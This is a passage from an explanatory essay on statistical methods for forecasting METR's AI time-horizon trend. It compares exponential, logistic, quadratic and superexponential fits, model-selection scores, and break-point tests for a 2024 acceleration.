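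Kwa and colleagues also have reasons for preferring a curve with only two adjustable numbers. They tried linear and hyperbolic curves, and both fitted poorly. The linear curve also does worse in the six-model example. When both fits are measured in raw minutes for a fair comparison, the exponential curve has an R² of 0.97, while a straight line fitted to the minutes has an R² of 0.72 and gives GPT-4 a horizon of minus 44 minutes.

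They considered more flexible curves but expected them to overfit, matching the noise in 12 data points and so predicting worse. A double exponential, in which growth speeds up, includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it will fit at least as well even if growth isn't speeding up. A logistic curve looks exponential early on, so until the data start to level off, they contain almost no information about where the ceiling is. Models in which growth is random and can shoot up to infinity often give very wide forecast ranges.

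A fifth-degree polynomial is an extreme example of what METR was trying to avoid. It has six adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all six points in the example, with an R² of exactly 1, but its values between the points are absurd. It puts the horizon at over an hour in June 2023, when the best measured model managed about four minutes, and at half a minute in July 2024. By early March 2026 it reaches 163 hours, almost a working month, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading measured model at that time, was about 12 hours.

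The main evidence for a constant growth rate is that when Kwa and colleagues extended the trend among models from 2023 to 2025 backward, it agreed with the trend since 2019. Forecasts depend heavily on this premise because the wait for a threshold is proportional to the doubling time.

Errors that multiply every horizon by the same factor don't change the doubling time. For all six models, the line passes inside METR's 95% interval for the measured horizon, so measurement uncertainty alone could produce misses of this size, even the one for GPT-4 1106.

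The last premise, that past scatter shows the size of future errors, is plausible for short-range forecasts. Models fall above or below the trend line partly because companies release them at irregular times and because some happen to suit METR's tasks better than others. Both will probably remain true for the next few releases, so those models may well miss the line by similar amounts. A forecast several years ahead is much more exposed to changes in the trend itself, and residuals can't measure a change that hasn't happened yet.

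Statistics textbooks say this last premise does not hold in general. The chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* warns that the size of residuals does not reliably indicate the size of true forecast errors. Hahn lists extrapolation beyond the range of the data among the hazards of regression. Kwa and colleagues expect real forecasts to have larger errors than their extrapolation implies, and attribute most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to differences between their tasks and real work.

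Any of the four premises can fail while the other three hold, so each needs its own test, starting with the shape of the curve.

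## Different curves that fit the same past

The shape of a trend is hard to test because curves with very different forecasts can fit the same past results almost equally well. The table compares five curves fitted to the six-model example by least squares on base-2 logarithms. The logistic curves are S-shaped and level off at a ceiling. The quadratic curves bend upward on the logarithmic scale, so their doubling time keeps shrinking.

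| Curve | Residual sum of squares | Reaches a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling of 640 minutes | 2.12 | Never |
| Logistic, ceiling of 6,400 minutes | 1.76 | Never |
| Exponential | 1.73 | October 2027 |
| Quadratic, half the best-fitting bend | 1.18 | February 2027 |
| Quadratic, best-fitting bend | 1.00 | November 2026 |

A typical model's measured time horizon differs from the worst-fitting of these curves by a factor of about 1.5 and from the best-fitting by a factor of 1.3. Despite this small difference in fit, their forecasts range from November 2026 to never. The lower ceiling is only twice the 320 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, so on that curve the slowdown was already well under way.

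The best-fitting quadratic has an advantage over the exponential because it has an extra adjustable number. Its doubling time falls from 321 days in March 2023 to 86 days in November 2025. This curve was too steep. According to Faisal, the best models in November 2026 could handle tasks of about a working week, about two doublings short of a month. But the curve with half the bend also fits better than the exponential, and the date it predicts for month-long tasks is still in the future.

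Flexible curves also give less stable dates. Removing a single measurement, the 3.6 minutes for GPT-4 1106 (a 2023 model), delays the date when the exponential reaches 167 hours by two and a half months. It delays the best-fitting quadratic's date by five months.

### Why an early logistic curve looks exponential

A logistic curve has the formula

h(t) = C / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where C is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, when the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the curve is very close to the exponential C × e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing this exponential by the logistic curve leaves 1 + e^(r(t − t₀)), so the logistic curve lies

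log₂(1 + e^(r(t − t₀)))

doublings below the exponential. The next table shows how the gap grows, with time measured in early doubling times (ln 2 / r).

| Time relative to midpoint | Exponential (share of ceiling) | Logistic (share of ceiling) | Gap (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 doubling times before | 6% | 6% | 0.09 |
| 2 before | 25% | 20% | 0.32 |
| 1 before | 50% | 33% | 0.58 |
| Midpoint | 100% | 50% | 1.00 |
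| 1 after | 200% | 67% | 1.58 |
| 2 after | 400% | 80% | 2.32 |

In the six-model example, a typical model lies 0.66 doublings from the fitted line. Two doubling times before the midpoint, the gap between the slowing curve and the original exponential is only half that distance, although the horizon has reached a fifth of its ceiling. At the midpoint, the gap is still only one and a half times that distance. Analysts would see less than the full gap because they don't know the original exponential. They fit a line to the points they have, and the early part of the slowdown makes that line less steep.

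With a doubling time of 137 days, the last two doubling times before the midpoint span nine months. A forecaster may see only a few new frontier models in that time, and could easily mistake the growing gap for a run of slightly disappointing releases. After the midpoint, the slowdown soon becomes obvious.

A logistic curve with a distant ceiling fits as well as an exponential, as the 6,400-minute curve shows. METR's claim on its website that a logistic curve is a poor fit, because growth in time horizons has shown no sign of slowing, is therefore too strong. METR's other objection, that early data can't show where the ceiling is, is more convincing. In the six-model example, the fit keeps improving slightly as the ceiling rises, so the data don't favor any particular ceiling.

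Residuals are more useful for ruling out the linear and hyperbolic curves that Kwa and colleagues rejected, because those curves differ from an exponential within the period the data cover. A hyperbolic curve, h = A / (T − t), stays nearly flat for years and then shoots up, reaching infinity at the date T, whereas the measured horizons rose steadily on a logarithmic scale.

### A plateau fitted to METR's data

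Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of METR's 15 state-of-the-art models and estimated its midpoint at June 6, 2025. The midpoint is the curve's inflection point, after which the horizon keeps growing but gains fewer minutes each month. They published the result in February 2026, so by their estimate the slowdown had begun eight months earlier.

They supported the estimate with a comparison of mean squared errors. The square roots in the table give a typical miss in minutes.

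| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) | What the fit optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 27.37 | 5 | Horizons in minutes |
| Two components, logistic | 203.69 | 14 | Passes and failures on tasks |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 | Logarithms of horizons |
| Two components, spline | 511.80 | 23 | Passes and failures on tasks |
| Two components, exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 | Passes and failures on tasks |

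The logistic curve's error is less than a tenth of the exponential's, but the logistic is the only curve in the table fitted to minimize this error. The two-component exponential model in the last row becomes an ordinary exponential when its second component is zero, so it could match METR's curve if it were fitted to minimize the error in minutes. Instead, its error is more than eight times as large. We therefore can't use the table to judge which shape is best.

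The logistic curve predicts that horizons will level off at a little under three and a half hours. Ge and colleagues don't give this ceiling, but it must be twice the curve's height at its midpoint, in early June 2025. The models nearest that date, o3 from April and Grok 4 from July, had horizons of 92 and 110 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The curve is typically off by about five minutes, so its height at the midpoint must be about 100 minutes.

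METR had already measured a horizon above that ceiling. The newest model in the paper's data is GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released on November 19, 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later, and METR added it to the chart on December 19, seven weeks before the date on the paper. Its horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes, the example used to introduce AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than three times the ceiling. By November, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week was about 12 times the ceiling, although METR had changed its task suite by then.

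METR's estimate of the doubling time for horizons also roughly halved between March 2025 and November 2026, while a logistic curve would have it lengthen. On such a curve, the doubling time at the midpoint is already twice its early value and keeps getting longer, so horizons should have doubled more and more slowly after June 2025.

### Growth from several technologies

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for why growth could look exponential and then stop. They divide a model's capability into a base component, which comes from training on large amounts of data, and a reasoning component, which comes from training the model to work through problems step by step. The horizon is

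h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each component follows its own logistic curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. When base capability levels off, growth in reasoning can keep the product rising roughly exponentially for a while. The fit puts the midpoint for base capability at November 21, 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and the midpoint for reasoning at June 6, 2026.

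They prove a theorem for a simplified version, a product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. The growth rate then falls by about one as each curve levels off, and after the last midpoint the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

On a logarithmic scale, growth in this simplified version can only slow down, because the logarithm of a logistic curve always bends downward, and so does a sum of such logarithms. The theorem therefore can't explain a doubling time that gets shorter. The full two-component model can, because the "1 +" in its formula allows reasoning to start contributing late and add a burst of growth.

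The two-component model is harder to refute than the single logistic curve. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Measured horizons have since risen well above both. An exponential that starts at o3's 110 minutes and doubles every 207 days, the rate in METR's first paper, reaches about 13 hours in November 2026, compared with about 40 hours measured for GPT-6 Astra. Ge and colleagues could reply that their forecast assumes no new breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that another one must have happened. But the model can't predict breakthroughs, so forecasters can't use it to determine when the plateau will come. Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts in the field.

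Their stated aim was only to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a much more confident title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract keeps the same modest aim and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that the next model released after the analysis landed well above the fitted curve. He agrees that every exponential must end, but argues that analysts tend to place the end at the moment they are looking. He also cites repeated official forecasts that growth in solar power would level off and that falling birth rates would stabilize. These are hand-picked failures, so they don't show how often such forecasts are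 right. His example of a trend that did level off is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines, much like the stacked logistic curves in Ge and colleagues' model, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted T years has an s / (T + s) chance of changing within the next s years. If we count from 2019, T is seven years and the chance of a change within two years is 2/9, or 22%. If we count from 2023, the chance rises to 40%. The rule also doesn't predict whether growth will slow down or speed up. It is a reasonable reply to someone who expects a plateau simply because plateaus are inevitable, but it only weakly supports a particular crossing date.

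### Four trajectories with almost equal scores

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared several curve shapes using a single method, which avoids the main problem in Ge and colleagues' table. Moss replaced METR's two separate steps with one Bayesian model, which combines prior assumptions with the data to give a probability for each possible result. It allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and each AI model to be better or worse than the trend at its release date.

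Moss tried four trajectories for AI ability over time. The linear one corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, and the quadratic one to growth that speeds up. The power law can do either, or slow down. The saturating trajectory is an S-curve. Their predictive scores differed by at most about six points, and their predictions for individual tasks were about equally accurate. The forecasts were much further apart:

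| Trajectory | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

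The linear and quadratic trajectories reach a one-month horizon ten months apart and a 125-year horizon two years and seven months apart. Moss chose the longer threshold because it may be relevant to the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated programming. The interval for each trajectory assumes that its shape is correct, so none of the intervals accounts for the differences between shapes. For the 125-year horizon, the linear and quadratic intervals overlap by only nine months.

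The power law's fitted exponent was above the value for exponential growth, so Moss found no support for growth that had been slowing all along. This doesn't rule out a ceiling, because an S-curve can speed up at first and slow down later. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date. The data hardly changed the prior assumption about that date, so the fitted date mostly reflects the assumption.

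One of the METR researchers who replied in the comments noted that METR had data going back to 2019 and guessed that only the linear trajectory and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Moss then added the older models and found the scores were even closer together, within about three points. None of the four smooth curves fit a change in the trend around 2024 well, so the longer series didn't show which shape was right.

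Most of the other comments were about Moss's claim that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold. But a statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss estimates that this disagreement changes crossing dates by only about a year, because it moves the whole curve up or down. The choice of trajectory can change them more, especially for distant thresholds.

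### Doubling times that keep shrinking

Superexponential forecasts assume that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction k of the previous doubling's time. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

months. If k is less than 1, the total never exceeds D / (1 − k), however many doublings there are. With a first doubling of four months and each later one 10% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The starting horizon doesn't affect this date at all, because the time for infinitely many doublings is the same from one minute as from one day.

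The next table starts from a five-hour horizon, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.5, and a first doubling of four months.

| Change in each doubling's length | Months to a one-month horizon | Months to a 125-year horizon | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% shorter | 15 | 25 | 27 |
| 10% shorter | 17 | 32 | 40 |
| 5% shorter | 18 | 44 | 80 |
| None (exponential) | 20 | 62 | Never |
| 10% longer | 25 | 137 | Never |

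For a one-month horizon, all five assumptions give dates within ten months of each other. For 125 years of work, the dates range from about two years away to more than eleven. This helps explain why the parameter for this speed-up can move the AI Futures Project's forecast by more than two decades. Recent data can't determine this parameter precisely, because making each doubling 10% shorter than the last shortens the first three doublings by only about five weeks in total. That is less than half the three months by which a typical model in the six-model example runs ahead of or behind the line.

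Kwa and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth eventually. If an AI system could do everything that human experts can, with at least a 50% success rate, its 50% horizon would be infinite because no task would be too long for it. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such a system arrived. But the argument depends on such a system being possible, and it doesn't establish when the acceleration would start. Horizons could grow exponentially until a few months before the system arrived, and the earlier data would show no sign of the change.

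Later models provide an early test of the superexponential curve in the scenario *AI 2027*. In August 2025, tdo posted METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5, which was 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the curve, which reached four hours by the end of the year, and doubted that any company would release a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon by then. No company did. According to a METR researcher's comment on Moss's post, the newest model in the data, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, had an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. That is about two and a half doublings below the scenario's four hours.

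A miss that large is evidence against the curve's level and timing, but growth can speed up without following that particular curve. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress since 2023, including METR's horizons. It fitted eight curve shapes to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. The best overall was a pair of straight lines on the logarithmic scale, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest. Several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI says it can't give a precise growth rate.

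The two shapes lead to very different forecasts, because growth is exponential again after a single switch to a steeper straight line, but every doubling is faster than the last on a smoothly accelerating curve. The fourth measure, which uses machine-learning problems and gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such conditions, but notes that the measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

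### What model-selection scores can settle

Since extra parameters always make residuals smaller, statisticians compare curves with scores that try to correct for this. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC, add a penalty for each fitted number. For n data points and k fitted numbers, including the size of the scatter, they are

AIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n

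Lower scores are better. Leave-one-out methods instead remove one point at a time, refit the curve to the others and measure how badly it predicts the missing point. In the six-model example, the scores disagree:

| Score (lower is better) | Exponential | Best-fitting quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| BIC | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| AIC with small-sample correction | 10.6 | 37.2 |
| Leave-one-out error (doublings) | 1.05 | 1.29 |

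AIC and BIC slightly favor the quadratic, but both formulas are approximations that work best with plenty of data. A common correction for small samples adds 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1) to AIC. The quadratic has four fitted numbers, including the scatter, so the denominator is only 1 and the correction adds 40 points. The corrected AIC strongly favors the exponential. This mostly shows that six points are too few for the formula, since the result depends almost entirely on the penalty.

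The exponential also has the lower leave-one-out error. Fitted without Claude Opus 4.5, the exponential predicts about 300 minutes for that model and the quadratic about 870. The measured value is 320. But most of the left-out points lie between others, where any reasonable curve will be roughly right. Only leaving out the first or last point tests a curve outside the range of the data, and only leaving out the last resembles forecasting.

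Moss's scores are also based on held-out data. They measure how well each trajectory predicts results on METR's tasks, which may be why they are so close. Moss's model allows each AI to be better or worse than the trend, so an AI's other results can largely determine its estimated ability, whatever the trajectory. The trajectory matters much more for future AI models, which have no results yet.

Forecasters can use these scores to reject a shape that fits the past badly, such as linear growth in minutes, or to detect when a flexible curve is following noise. They can't use them to distinguish an exponential from a logistic curve that would start to slow next year, because the two are nearly identical over all existing results. In that case, forecasters should give little weight to a tiny difference in score and have to rely on other knowledge, such as how fast developers can expand their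 computing power.

To account for small differences in fit, Epoch AI checked how easily its ranking of the curves changed. It repeatedly removed one observation, or a block of 10% of the data for series with daily values, and compared the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing fits. The method is approximate, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but it avoids declaring a single winner when one model's result could reverse the ranking.

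### The shape depends on the unit

Whether capability grows exponentially also depends on how it is measured. The same time horizons curve sharply upward on an ordinary chart and form a roughly straight line on a logarithmic one. Which chart better represents capability depends on whether going from one hour to two is as large an improvement as going from ten hours to eleven, or from ten to twenty.

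*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure can show which shape of curve AI progress follows. A claim about the shape of growth needs an interval scale, on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Benchmark scores and time horizons are related to capability, but equal increases in them may not be equal increases in capability. If Lewis is right, "AI capabilities are growing exponentially" and "AI capabilities are leveling off" both lack a clear meaning until someone specifies a measure.

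This objection doesn't affect every forecast. "An AI model will have a one-month time horizon by October 2027" is a claim about task length, so METR can test it without deciding how much better that model is in general. The unit still matters when making the forecast, because forecasters usually extend whichever line looks straight, and a trend that is straight in one unit can curve in another.

Nguyen and Fithian show how this could happen with METR's tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI models from the models' successes and failures, and compared it with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

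Both GPT-4 models in the six-model example have horizons within the flat stretch, and those two points account for much of the quadratic's upward bend. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's method gives substantially different horizons, some outside METR's 95% intervals. Part of the apparent acceleration since 2023 could therefore come from how difficulty is converted into minutes.

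Over the whole range, the conversion has mattered less. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's ability directly, on a scale that doesn't use minutes. After they stretched and shifted this scale to match METR's chart, it agreed almost perfectly with the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). So far, exponential growth in horizons has been nearly the same as steady growth in ability.

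This may not continue for longer tasks. The longest tasks in the TH1.1 suite take people about 30 hours. If a two-month project is barely harder for an AI than a one-month project, steady growth in ability will make horizons double faster and faster. If long projects require skills that shorter ones don't, the same growth will look like a plateau. Nguyen and Fithian consider either possible, and there is no way to tell which will happen from the short tasks alone.

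## How the estimate depends on the years included

The doubling time fitted to METR's series depends heavily on where the fit starts. If a single growth rate held throughout, a line fitted to any part of the series would give roughly the same doubling time. METR reports doubling times for three starting years on each of its two older task suites. The last column below applies the TH1.1 rate to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

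| Models released since | TH1 (days) | TH1.1 (days) | One-month horizon at the TH1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 197 | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | February 2027 |

The blog post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of four months for 2024–2025 models and three months for 2025 models alone. Those match METR's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the post seems to have shifted each window by a year. Its headline figure of tenfold growth a year uses a compromise doubling time of 3.5 months.

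Growth may have sped up, or the shorter windows may just give less reliable estimates. To tell which, an analyst needs to know how uncertain a fitted slope is.

### Why short windows lose precision so quickly

The standard error of a slope, which is the typical size of its error, is

SE(b) = s / √Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(d − d̄)²

Here s is the residual standard error, and Sxx measures how widely the release dates spread around their average. The formula assumes that each model's deviation from the line is independent of the others'.

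Suppose frontier models appear at a steady pace of k a year for L years. There are then about kL models. Evenly spread dates have a variance of L²/12, so Sxx is about kL³/12 and

SE(b) ≈ s × √(12/k) × L^(−3/2)

Halving the window multiplies the uncertainty in the fitted slope by 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. The shorter window contains half as many models, and because they are closer together in time, a model that falls a given distance from the trend tilts the line more.

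The next table assumes one new frontier model every three months. It also assumes a true doubling time of 137 days and a scatter of 0.66 doublings, the values from the six-model example.

| Models | Months covered | Standard error (doublings per year) | Typical 95% interval for the doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1.18 | 47 to no upper limit |
| 8 | 21 | 0.41 | 100–219 |
| 16 | 45 | 0.14 | 123–155 |
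| 32 | 93 | 0.05 | 132–143 |

With only four models, the interval includes a slope of zero, so the data couldn't rule out that growth had stopped.

The four 2025 models in the six-model example happen to lie closer to their line than this, with a scatter of 0.34 doublings and an R² of 0.93. A line fitted to those four has a slope of 0.00831 doublings per day, or a doubling time of 120 days. But Sxx falls from 757,071 for all six models to 44,490, so the standard error of the slope is 0.34/√44,490, or 0.0016.

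With four 2025 models and two fitted numbers, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side of the estimate. The interval for the slope is 0.0015 to 0.0152 doublings per day, or a doubling time of 66 to 690 days. The usual multiplier of two, which is suitable only for large samples, would give about 87 to 193 days and badly understate the uncertainty. For all six models, the 95% interval is 106 to 192 days.

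### The first and last models decide most of the slope

Models near the ends of a series have the most leverage, or influence on the fitted line. If we draw a line from each point to the average point of the data, the least-squares slope is a weighted average of those lines' slopes. Each weight is proportional to the squared distance between the point's date and the average date.

| Model | Weight, all six models | Weight, 2025 models only |
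|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 47% | – |
| GPT-4 1106 | 17% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 33% |
| o3 | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20% | 51% |

In the six-model fit, the first and last models account for two-thirds of the weight. Doubling GPT-4 0314's measured horizon from 3.5 to 7 minutes would lengthen the doubling time from 137 days to 153, but doubling Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from one hour to two would change it by only three days.

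The first and last models matter even more in the four-model fit. Dropping Claude 3.7 Sonnet lengthens the doubling time from 120 days to 158, and dropping Claude Opus 4.5 instead shortens it to 95.

This sensitivity is hard to see in the residuals because a model with high leverage pulls the fitted line toward itself. Claude Opus 4.5 is only 0.16 doublings below the line fitted to all four 2025 models, but it is 0.66 doublings below a line fitted to the other three, which predicts 504 minutes instead of 320.

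Leverage also helps explain why the doubling time is so short for windows that start in 2024. The six-model example has no model from that year, but METR separately measured a time horizon of about five minutes on the TH1.1 tasks for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Adding GPT-4o to the example gives the following fits.

| Models included | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
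| Four from 2025 | 120 | 66–690 | 0.93 |
| The same, plus GPT-4o | 90 | 68–134 | 0.97 |
| The same, plus both GPT-4 models from 2023 | 131 | 96–206 | 0.91 |

The last two doubling times are very close to METR's figures for models since 2024 and since 2023. Including one earlier model shortens the estimate by a month, and including two more lengthens it by six weeks. The estimate shifts because progress was uneven. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 5 minutes, about half a doubling in 14 months. Over the next nine months it rose twelvefold, to one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

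A window that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the flat period and includes all of the jump, so the 89-day figure doesn't show that the most recent growth was the fastest. A fit to the 2025 models alone gives slower growth, although the interval around that rate is too wide to be sure that growth was slower.

### How METR lengthened its series

Most of the tasks in METR's first paper came from suites whose shortest tasks take people about a minute, and these were too hard for the earliest language models. To measure models released before 2023, Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 new tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, which extended the series back to GPT-2 in 2019. In an exploratory analysis without the new tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster than the 2019–2025 rate.

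Fitting only the 2024 models gave a doubling time of 143 days, compared with 207 days for the whole series. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report noted that horizons might now be doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this.

Kwa and colleagues also found that o3, the newest model in the paper, lay above the long-run trend, with a p-value of 0.006. This means that if the old trend still held, a result at least this extreme would have a 0.6% probability. The result also held when they used the tasks' graded scores instead of passes and failures.

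Checking all 12 frontier models for unusual results would have given about a 7% chance of at least one p-value this low, assuming independent tests. But the newest model is the natural one to check for a recent change, so this isn't a strong objection. The bigger limitation is that a single model could be above the line because the trend sped up, because there was a one-time jump, or because the model happened to suit the tasks.

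### Testing for a change of slope

An analyst can test for a change of slope at a known date by fitting separate lines before and after it and dividing the difference between their slopes by its standard error. Among the seven models in the last row of the refits above, the three from 2023 and 2024 have a doubling time of 859 days, and the four from 2025 have one of 120 days. The slopes differ by 4.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.025 with seven points and four fitted numbers.

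This would be fairly good evidence of a change if someone had named the break date in advance, but the date was chosen because the chart is visibly flat before 2025. Random scatter always makes some stretches look steeper than others, so anyone who searches for the most striking break will tend to find one even in a series with a constant rate.

Seven models can be split in four places with at least two on each side. A simple, cautious correction multiplies the p-value by four, which raises it to 0.10, so the result is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

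Choosing the break date from the data raises the false-alarm rate even in long series. Suppose an analyst tests for a shift in the average of a long series and searches the middle 70% of it for the break. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the analyst has to raise the threshold for the squared test statistic from 3.8 to about 8.7. A result that would have a p-value of 0.003 if the date had been chosen in advance therefore has a p-value of about 0.05 after the search.

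Searching for a new break in the trend after each impressive release creates more chances for a false alarm. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd asked whether Anthropic's Mythos model had already broken away from the faster trend that began in 2024.

Several people have looked for a break in METR's series. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* found that two connected lines, meeting in February or March 2024, fit the record-setting models better than a single line, as measured by BIC. The post repeated the comparison thousands of times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the models, and the two lines continued to score better.

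A commenter with experience of such fits warned that the estimated date of the break is often unstable, and asked for its distribution. The middle half of the estimates ran from late February to early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

This check shows that no single model is responsible for the break. It can't rule out chance, because the smaller samples all come from the same data. If random scatter made the 2023 models look flat, most of the samples would include that scatter too.

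Another post, *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations*, found that a broken line had a better AIC than either a straight line or a quadratic. But AIC and BIC don't fully correct for the search over break dates either. Their usual formulas count the break date as one extra parameter, and searching over dates gives a curve more freedom to fit noise than an ordinary parameter does.

Korenblit got a more cautious result from a Bayesian model. The break again fell in early 2024, and the slope afterward was more than seven times as steep. But Korenblit called the support for the broken line "a lean, not a clear win," because the two models fitted almost equally well and the broken line received only 64% of the weight when they were combined using weights chosen to predict well.

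### The 2024 acceleration in other measures

A second data source can help, because noise in METR's tasks shouldn't produce a break in unrelated tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks, grew 90% faster after April 2024. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024. A 40% higher rate would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

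Both measures show progress speeding up, but by different amounts and from different dates. Estimates for METR's series alone also vary. They place the break in either early or late 2024, and the increase in the growth rate ranges from 40% to more than sevenfold.

The size of the ECI acceleration depends on a few early models. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 118.6 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, or 4.2 points a year. If we start seven weeks earlier, with Megatron-Turing NLG's score of 110.0, the rate is 7.9 points a year. From GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the best score rose by 16.6 points a year.

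The speed-up is therefore fourfold from one starting point and twofold from the other. Joining end points is cruder than fitting a line, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the start. Epoch AI's 95% interval for Megatron-Turing NLG is 94 to 127, so its true score could be as high as GPT-4 Turbo's.

The best curve in Epoch AI's later comparison divides models by type instead of by date. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This division is less vulnerable to a search for the best date, because a model's type doesn't depend on its score, but analysts still chose it after seeing the acceleration.

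The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, months after most estimates of the break. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that several models without this kind of reasoning were already on the faster trend. Some commenters suggested that before developers released reasoning models, they had started using more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes.

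In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist gives another reason to be careful with a series of record-setting models. The best overall ECI score began rising about twice as fast in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster and took the lead. Anthropic's models didn't make a similar change until late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, but an analyst who looks only at the overall record could mistake Anthropic's later change for a second acceleration of the whole field.

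Growth has likely accelerated somewhat since 2023. ECI and METR's horizons both show it, and METR's November 2026 doubling time of about 3.6 months comes partly from models that didn't exist when people first proposed a break in the trend. But the two measures aren't fully independent, because they cover many of the same models. Epoch AI also points out that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where computers can easily check answers. Growth may have changed less in other areas.

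### A sharper break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from its own codebase. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning, so lower values are better. The measure doesn't depend on solving tasks. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the series for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

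A fit with two line segments puts the break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

Searching for the best break date is unlikely to explain a change this large, but its size is much less certain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. The ratio of the recent slope to the earlier one is especially unstable when the earlier slope is close to zero. If the loss had fallen by 0.04 a year before the break instead of 0.022, the same recent rate would be a fourfold acceleration.

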